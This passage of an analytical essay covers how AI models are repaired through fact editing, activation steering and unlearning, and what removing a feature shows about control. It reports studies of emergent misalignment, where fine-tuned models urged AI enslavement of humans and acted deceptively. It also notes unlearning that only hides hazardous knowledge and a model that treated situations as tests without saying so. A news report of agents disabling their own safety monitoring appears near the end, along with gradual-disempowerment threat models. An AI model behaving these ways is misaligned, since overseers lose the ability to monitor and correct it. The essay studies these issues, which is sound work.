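The mathematics of the third step shows why the edit spreads. For any other input k′, the smallest change shifts the layer's output by

(v − Wk) × (k · k′) / (k · k)

The first part is the correction for the museum. The fraction measures how much k′ overlaps with k. If they don't overlap, the fraction is zero and the edit has no effect on k′. If the name of another museum has an overlap of 0.3, its output moves by 30% of the correction, which may be enough to change the closing day the model gives for that museum too. Practical methods reduce this side effect by also penalising changes to the outputs for a sample of other inputs. But a layer with 4,096 inputs has room for only 4,096 directions that don't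 overlap at all, and a language model represents far more things than that.

A shift too small to matter after one edit may matter after a thousand. *KLOD* (2026), which proposes a way to limit such shifts, cites studies in which models forgot earlier edits or became worse at reasoning and answering questions as edits accumulated. A thorough test therefore has to cover more than the edited fact. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to stop models reciting memorised text. For each edit, it checks whether the model can still produce the same words where they belong, whether its predictions change on random text, and whether it does worse on standard tests. It also applies 100 edits in a row, in three different orders.

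Many edits do not survive further training, even on unrelated material. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), the success of edits fell by an average of 38.1% after researchers fine-tuned all of a model's parameters, and by 28.7% after they used LoRA. The more facts they had edited, the larger the share that disappeared. In one case, however, success rose by 3.37 percentage points because edits that had failed at first began to work. The models tested, including GPT2-XL and Llama 2, are old and small by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

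Engineers can also adjust a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its parameters. This method, activation steering, adds a fixed list of numbers at some layer to push answers towards a quality such as honesty or brevity. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models, which gives 4,422 possible side effects per model. Even if steering one behaviour had only a 5% chance of disturbing each of the other 66, independently, it would have about a 97% chance of disturbing at least one.

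Side effects were common and often one-sided, so that steering one behaviour changed another, but steering the second did not change the first. Ong and colleagues could still largely predict them before steering. The size of the side effects depended mainly on which behaviour they steered, and the model's ordinary internal activity indicated the direction. This is encouraging for repair, because engineers who can predict a side effect can test for it or choose another method.

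### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The strictest standard is exact unlearning. If T is the training procedure, D the full data and F the part to be forgotten, the repaired model must match

T(D without F)

which is the model that training would have produced if F had never been there. Training involves chance, so "match" means that every possible model must be as likely to result from unlearning as from training without F.

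Retraining without F meets this standard by definition. A method that requires less computation is to divide the data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. To remove the influence of one photograph, the owner retrains only the model that was trained on it, which takes a twentieth of the computation. But each model is trained on much less data, and the saving disappears if deletion requests arrive for all 20 parts.

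Neither option is attractive for a large language model, so researchers mostly use approximate methods. A typical one reverses ordinary training:

1. Engineers collect examples of what the model should forget and of what it should keep.
2. They adjust the parameters to make the model's error on the first set larger.
3. At the same time they train it normally on the second set, to limit the damage.
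4. They stop when the model fails on the first set and still does well on the second.

The procedure minimises error(keep) − λ × error(forget), where λ sets the weight given to forgetting. The error on the forgotten material can grow without limit, so a high λ or too many training steps can ruin the whole model.

These methods can make a model fail the questions its owner wants it to fail, but the model may lose other knowledge too. Su (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, found that the damage was greatest for knowledge close to the target and weaker for more distant subjects, but still reached other fields. A model made to forget how to build chemical weapons may get worse at ordinary chemistry, and slightly worse at seemingly unrelated subjects. Su could partly predict the damage by comparing the material to be forgotten with the test material. According to *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM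 Unlearning* (2026), most evaluations check only whether the target is gone and whether the model's general ability has survived. A model that had lost knowledge of just one neighbouring subject could pass both checks.

The target may not be gone either. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This would help explain why later training, even on harmless material, can bring back what a model seemed to have forgotten. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) investigates this weakness. A survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, concludes that tests of a model can't yet establish that its later versions, or the databases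 and memory connected to it, are free of the target.

Exact unlearning would not suit every repair, even if it took little compute. It fits a case like Everalbum's, where the FTC objected to the use of certain photographs. But a model retrained without one dangerous document might still infer the same content from many harmless ones. An owner who wants to remove a behaviour, whatever data taught it, needs a test of success other than whether particular data was removed.

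### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In most of these examples, a repair damages something related to its target. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that a narrow change can also affect unrelated behaviour. They fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes and not to tell the user. When asked questions that had nothing to do with code, the models then asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

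In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the study (2026). The researchers had picked the eight questions in that set because they produced interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of misaligned answers was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

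Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 openly available models. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and, for comparison, twice on secure code, using different random starting conditions each time. GPT-4o misbehaved as before. Only two of the open models misbehaved in both runs, and both were very large, with more than 200 billion parameters. Three more misbehaved in one run.

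The broad misbehaviour also appeared late in training, after the models had learned most of the coding task. In DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, it had not appeared by step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned at least 93% of the task. Stopping at the last point before the misbehaviour appeared kept an average of 93% of the task performance across the affected models. Outsiders can't stop GPT-4o's training at a chosen step, but cutting the size of each adjustment to 3% of the usual value removed about three-quarters of the misbehaviour.

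This suggests that careful engineers can avoid the problem, with two reservations. Schreiber and Goldstein found the safe stopping point by testing for misbehaviour, so an engineer needs to know what to test for. Stopping training early also made little difference to how one of the two large models responded to prompts designed to provoke bad answers.

Once the misbehaviour has appeared, it is harder to tell whether a repair has worked. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a model that had learned to give reckless financial advice seemed to recover after only 40 examples of sound advice. It stayed well behaved even when the researchers trained it on reckless advice again. But the sound answers were much longer than the reckless ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and renewed training on reckless advice could make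 the model misbehave again. They fine-tuned only one model, with 14 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

Steering a model towards one quality can greatly improve that quality but only partly repair the model's other behaviour. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial data raised a model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the model towards honesty raised that score to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with another, well above the original level. But 24.2% and 20.8% of its answers, respectively, were still misaligned.

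Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* observes that the competing explanations rest on different models and data, so nobody has been able to test them against one another. The misbehaviour also varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control or violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things.

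### What interpretability can and cannot yet deliver

Engineers could repair models more precisely if they understood the mechanism behind each behaviour. Interpretability research tries to supply that understanding, and Anthropic's team spent years trying to break networks into parts and describe how the parts work together. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team was prioritising safety work likely to be useful within 18 months. One reason was that Anthropic increasingly needed such research to understand misbehaviour in its models and catch it as it happens. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

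A newer approach translates a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with two copies of the model. The first describes a list of internal numbers in words, and the second tries to recover the numbers from the words alone. Training rewards both for an accurate recovery, so the description has to carry information about the numbers. Training does not directly reward the description for being true, though the researchers found that descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally treated a situation as a test without saying so.

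Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that monitor a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what it writes may miss more.

These tools help most with diagnosis. They can indicate what a model was responding to when it misbehaved, and so which training data or reward to examine. Changing the behaviour still requires one of the methods above, with its side effects. Work on individual neurons may help with both tasks. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons they selected could steer behaviour about as well as trained methods, and could help an auditor find hidden behaviours in a fine-tuned model.

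### Which repairs are reliable

Engineers can reliably repair the ordinary code around a model, such as the rule behind the argmax bias in Twitter's cropper. They can also reliably reduce a common error if people agree on the right answer, a representative test reveals the error, and customers accept that the new version will change other answers too. Errors in face analysis and flu estimates met these conditions.

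Correcting a single fact in a model usually works at first, but to keep it corrected, the model's owner has to retest the edit after every update, along with all earlier edits and anything closely related to them.

No current method can change one behaviour of a large model and guarantee that the others stay the same. Engineers also cannot yet confirm that a large language model has permanently lost a capability, unless they retrain it without any data that might have taught it that capability. Bias that works through proxies, as at Amazon, is also difficult to repair because engineers have no test set that identifies which term to check next.

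## Does removal show that control is kept or lost?

Removing a feature can look like an admission that its owner couldn't fix it, because repairs to large models are still so imprecise. The owner could reply that the feature disappeared on its orders, which shows control. The disagreement is partly about what "control" means. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes goals that come about whatever anyone does, such as the sun rising.

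Under this definition, control always belongs to somebody and exists at a particular level. Twitter's general goal was to have previews that looked good and didn't embarrass anyone, and its narrower goal was to have a saliency model that found good crops. It could fail at the narrower goal and still achieve the general one by dropping the model. Chin and colleagues treat the ability to abandon a failed goal as part of control, because some goals turn out to be unreachable or no longer worth reaching. But they also count giving up at the first failure as a way of losing control, so removing a feature could show either that control was kept or that it was lost.

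### The argument that the owner kept control

1. The owner noticed that a feature was behaving badly.
2. The owner decided to end the feature.
3. The feature ended.
4. Anyone who can notice what a system does, decide to end it and be obeyed controls that system.
5. Therefore, the owner controlled the system.

Owners did notice faults, but often because people outside the company told them, as happened with embarrassing errors at Google, Twitter, Facebook and Apple. An owner who finds out this way can act only on faults that somebody spots and publicises.

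The claim that owners chose to remove these features is better supported. Courts and lawmakers forced some removals, but most of the removals Johnson and colleagues studied were voluntary. An owner who removes a feature under public pressure has still decided to remove it, just as a driver who brakes for a child in the road has still decided to brake.

Owners could reliably end a function, but not always a habit that a model had learned. Facebook's Trending module disappeared completely. OpenAI's Nerdy personality ended too, but the goblin references continued in a later model.

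The argument is weakest where it assumes that stopping a system amounts to controlling it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) distinguishes causal control, the power to bring about effects, from rational control, in which behaviour responds to reasons. One of its examples is a man whose agoraphobia keeps him indoors when somebody in the street needs help, even though he agrees that he ought to go out. Removing a feature shows that its owners had causal control over whether it ran, but not that they could have made it run properly.

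### The argument that the owner lost control

1. The owner wanted to keep the feature and get rid of the fault.
2. An owner able to correct the fault would have done so.
3. The owner removed the feature instead.
4. Therefore, the owner was unable to correct the fault.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but some owners had little interest in keeping the feature. Twitter concluded that people should crop their own pictures. Amazon's recruiting software was bad at finding engineers, so its scores would have been useless even without the bias.

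Removing a feature also doesn't show that its owner was unable to correct the fault, because the repair may have cost too much. A household might throw out a £20 toaster because an electrician charges £60 to mend it. Google closed Flu Trends 17 days after members of its own team had published a much better model, so inability can't explain that removal.

A defender of the argument could say instead that an owner able to correct the fault with little enough work would have done so. This is more plausible, but it supports only the conclusion that the repair would have taken more work than it was worth. That still lends the original argument some support, because poor fine-grained control is one reason why repairs take so much work. If every change to a model disturbs other behaviours, somebody has to find and fix those too. But a repair can also involve a lot of routine work, such as collecting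 photographs of urns.

### A model of the choice

A simple model shows how little a removal reveals about the owner's abilities. Suppose a repair costs C and succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, the firm keeps a feature worth V, less h for whatever harm remains. If it fails, the firm removes the feature, which is then worth 0, and has still spent C. The firm attempts the repair only if

p(V − h) − C > 0

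The figures in the table are invented.

| | Minor feature | Major feature |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the feature (V) | 10 | 100 |
| Remaining harm (h) | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of the repair (C) | 8 | 8 |
| Chance of success (p) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Expected gain from trying | −0.8 | 11.6 |
| Firm's choice | Remove | Attempt repair |

The firm removes a feature that it could probably fix and tries to repair another, though that repair will probably fail. Both repairs cost the same, but the second feature is worth enough more to outweigh the lower odds of fixing it.

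Setting the expected gain to zero gives the break-even probability, C / (V − h). For the minor feature this is 8/8, or 1, so even a repair that was certain to work would only break even. Anyone who sees the firm drop this feature therefore learns nothing about p. For the major feature the break-even probability is 8/98, or about 8%. If the firm dropped this feature without trying to repair it, it must have thought a repair had no more than about an 8% chance of working.

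Outsiders rarely know all these values, so they have to judge from the removal itself. Suppose 800 minor features and 200 major ones develop faults. In each group, half the faults are easy to repair, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. The firms remove all 800 minor features. They try to repair the 200 major ones, fail with 10 of the easy faults and 80 of the hard ones, and remove those 90 features too. Of the 890 features removed, 480, or 54%, had hard faults.

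With no information about a particular case, the chance of a hard fault is 50%. Learning that the firm removed the feature raises it to only 54%. A record of a failed repair raises it to 89%, since 80 of the 90 features that firms dropped after trying to fix them had hard faults.

The model leaves out output blocks, which can make a repair pointless even when it would work. Suppose a photo app is worth 100 and blocking one label reduces its value to 99. A repair that restored the label but left a harm of 2 would make the app worth only 98, so the firm would do better to keep the block, even if the repair were free and certain to succeed. Google's long refusal to unblock "gorilla" may therefore reflect the label's low value more than its engineers' abilities.

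V and h also include only the gains and harms that reach the firm. If software wrongly rejects a job applicant who never finds out, the employer loses nothing unless it misses out on a good employee or someone eventually sues. The model applies only after the firm has decided to act on the fault, and a firm may never decide to act if other people bear the harm.

### The argument about power over users

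Both arguments ask only whether the owner has control. A third position is that the switch mainly shows a firm's power over the people its software affects:

1. Whoever can end or restore a feature for everyone has power over the people it affects.
2. Firms can do this, and those people seldom can.
3. Therefore, a removal shows the firm's power over those people.

The first premise is true even when people welcome the removal. A landlord who controls a building's heating has power over the tenants, including those who are glad when it goes off in May.

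Users can turn some features off themselves, but this protects only the person who does it. Customers can turn off Ask Photos on their own phones, and Facebook users can choose a chronological feed. An iPhone owner who turned off Apple's news summaries no longer saw false headlines under the BBC's name, but the BBC couldn't turn the summaries off for everybody else. It asked Apple not to bring them back, but Apple did. Job applicants can't switch off an employer's screening software at all.

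A defender of the firms might point out that users often prompt removals. Facebook disabled a whole recommendation feature after one former employee posted a screenshot. She had influence only because the error was visible and other people noticed. Regulators can sometimes act where users can't, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in the Rite Aid case.

This third argument is compatible with the other two, because one party can have control where another lacks it. A company might adjust a feed exactly as it wishes while the people reading it can't get the feed they want. But the argument needs a qualification, because removing a feature can both show that a firm has power over users and give some of that power to them. Twitter used its power over users to remove the cropper, but then left most decisions about cropping to them.

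### What a switch needs to count as control

Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop, in which somebody or something senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes and then senses again. An off switch provides only the intervention. For it to give the owner control over a harmful system, five conditions have to hold:

1. The owner detects the fault while stopping it can still help.
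2. The owner can separate the faulty part from whatever has to keep running.
3. Somebody has the authority to stop it and knows enough to judge when.
4. The owner and the people who rely on the system can afford to lose it.
5. The harmful effects stop when the system does.

Detection can fail because the evidence arrives late, as it did at Zillow, or because of what the system itself does. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents doing routine coding work had weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring.

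Twitter could separate its cropper from the features that had to keep running, and Apple could do the same with its news summaries. A behavior that has spread through a model's training is harder to isolate. If no single component produces it, the owner may have to choose between accepting it and withdrawing the whole model.

Harmful effects often continue after a system stops, as they did in the Dutch benefits scandal and the experiment on X's feed. In such cases, turning the system off can only prevent further harm, and other measures are needed to deal with the harm already done.

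### Authority and "meaningful human control"

A person can have the authority to stop a system and still lack control over it. This problem became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention after launch. Many participants agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but there was no detailed theory of what that meant.

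Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a human's presence isn't enough for meaningful human control. Their example is someone "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", who has too little information and too few options to influence the outcome. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that a supervisor may be ineffective if the system works at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities. Meaningful human control also remains vague and contested as a legal concept.

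Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, and that it would behave differently if those were different. One image classifier usually told wolves from huskies correctly, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It was tracking the wrong property, and would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

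The second condition, tracing, requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid an accident when it happens but is still responsible for deciding to drink. By the same reasoning, a company that can't prevent a particular error once its software is running may still be responsible for releasing the software with too little testing. Switching the feature off later doesn't remove that responsibility.

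The tracking condition distinguishes between cases that otherwise look alike. Twitter's cropper failed it because it produced the same crop whatever a person's reason for posting the picture. Removing the cropper helped because people could then crop pictures according to their own reasons. Google's block on "gorilla" responds to a good reason, avoiding a racist insult, but it applies whatever the picture shows.

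People with the authority to intervene must also prepare to use it. Modern aircraft have systems that automatically swerve to avoid a collision, and the pilot can override them. Van den Hoven argues that pilots must check beforehand, or have someone else check, whether the aircraft's systems will allow them to do what they ought to do. If they don't, and the systems prevent them from acting in an emergency, they may be responsible for the result. A software company could follow the same principle by rehearsing a shutdown before launch and recording what else stops working.

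Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can meet their conditions while pursuing bad goals. They also require the system to track human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, but leave open whose reasons these should be. A feed could closely track its owner's reasons but not its readers', which is the complaint behind the argument about power over users.

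### Two positions and many faults

A person who can only turn a feature on or off can do little to control it, even with good information and full authority. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described this limit in 1956 in his law of requisite variety. To keep a result steady, a regulator needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances that could upset it.

In the simplest version, using the same response for two different disturbances always produces two different outcomes. With D disturbances and R responses, the regulator can therefore reduce the number of outcomes to D/R at best. If 12 things can go wrong and the regulator has 2 responses, at least 6 outcomes remain, although the owner wants only one.

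An off switch differs from this simple version because "off" removes the feature and so produces the same outcome for all 12 disturbances. If the owner of a photo app wants only to avoid insulting albums, switching albums off works against every fault, including those nobody has thought of. If the owner also wants customers to have albums, "off" always fails, and "on" works only when there is no fault. A switch can therefore be very good at preventing harm without helping to keep a service running well.

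In many homes, the thermostat also has only two positions, but it keeps a room comfortable by turning the heating on and off many times a day. Ten on-or-off decisions in a row allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different patterns. Chin and colleagues therefore count how often a system can intervene as part of its variety. Companies can't use their switches this way, since customers would hardly tolerate a feature that turned on and off every hour. Google and Apple each took months to restore the features they had paused.

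Owners can gain variety by dividing a product into parts. A photo app with separate switches for tags, search and albums has 8 combinations, while one with a single switch has 2. Adjustable settings provide many more, but having enough responses is necessary for control, not sufficient. Facebook could give the "angry" reaction any weight, but if no weight reduces outrage without also burying useful reporting, setting the weight more precisely won't help.

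### What happens as dependence grows

The remaining condition, that people can do without the system, becomes harder to meet over time. In 1980 David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described a dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee all its harms. By the time the harms are clear, people depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

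In the decision model, if a minor feature becomes a major one and its value rises from 10 to 100, the break-even probability falls from 100% to about 8%. The firm will then attempt repairs it would have rejected before, although its engineers are no better at making them. Dependence on a feature can therefore make an owner look more capable of repair when it has only become less willing to remove the feature.

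Size alone doesn't create this kind of dependence. Zillow closed a business that brought in about two-thirds of its revenue, because it expected further losses. Small trials can reveal some harms before many people rely on a system, but they miss effects that appear only once it is widely used, such as political parties adapting their posts to a feed's ranking.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what could happen if whole societies came to depend on AI. They argue that people influence economies, cultures and states in two ways. Some influence is explicit, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The rest exists because these systems need human work. A government that lives on taxes from its workers has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. States that live on oil revenue have less reason to respond to their citizens, and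 the same might be true of a state that lived on taxes from AI profits.

Competition could lead to a loss of control without any AI seeking power. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to firms that left decisions to AI, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. Each AI system might do what its owner had asked while the economy as a whole moved away from what people wanted. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could weaken society's usual means of correcting its course, perhaps irreversibly. An off switch on each system would then be of limited use, because no single system would be at fault and people would rely on them too much to turn them all off.

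*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a related loss, in which people have fewer ways to influence the systems that matter most as they are pushed out of them. In Ashby's terms, they lose variety even if they can still switch the systems off.

The main objections come from *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of notes that their writer calls very rough. The writer argues that people who no longer earned wages could still own capital, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. The few leaders who controlled the most powerful systems could ask AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and would have strong reasons to cooperate to prevent it. The convincing versions of gradual disempowerment therefore require AI that doesn't do what people want, or end with a small group of people holding power. The writer guesses that everyone losing power despite technically aligned AI is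 about a tenth as likely as those alternatives.

Formal ownership may protect people less than this suggests. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend it. This example supports either side, because British monarchs lost much of their power through civil war and revolution rather than a gradual, unnoticed drift. If power becomes extremely concentrated, most people still lose their influence, and only a small group can switch the systems off.

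The same notes also object that a gradual problem gives people time to understand and respond to it, and that AI could help them. They add that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might give people more effective control, since it could be more competent than they are. Collingridge's dilemma is a reason for caution about the first objection, because people may not understand a problem until it is hard to change course. The second objection depends on whether people can still take the decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change objectives and rules, and treats their disempowerment as permanent only if they also have no realistic way to regain influence.

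Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario treats society as too passive, because it describes feedback that makes the problem worse but leaves out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest and political conflict. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. The objection is somewhat unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss attempts to resist and explain why competition might defeat them. But they offer little evidence about how strong the resistance would be.

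Many removals, including those of England's exam algorithm and the American home-care formulas, are examples of the resistance Jedlička has in mind. In both cases, though, people could take over the work, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a future in which there may be nobody left to do so.
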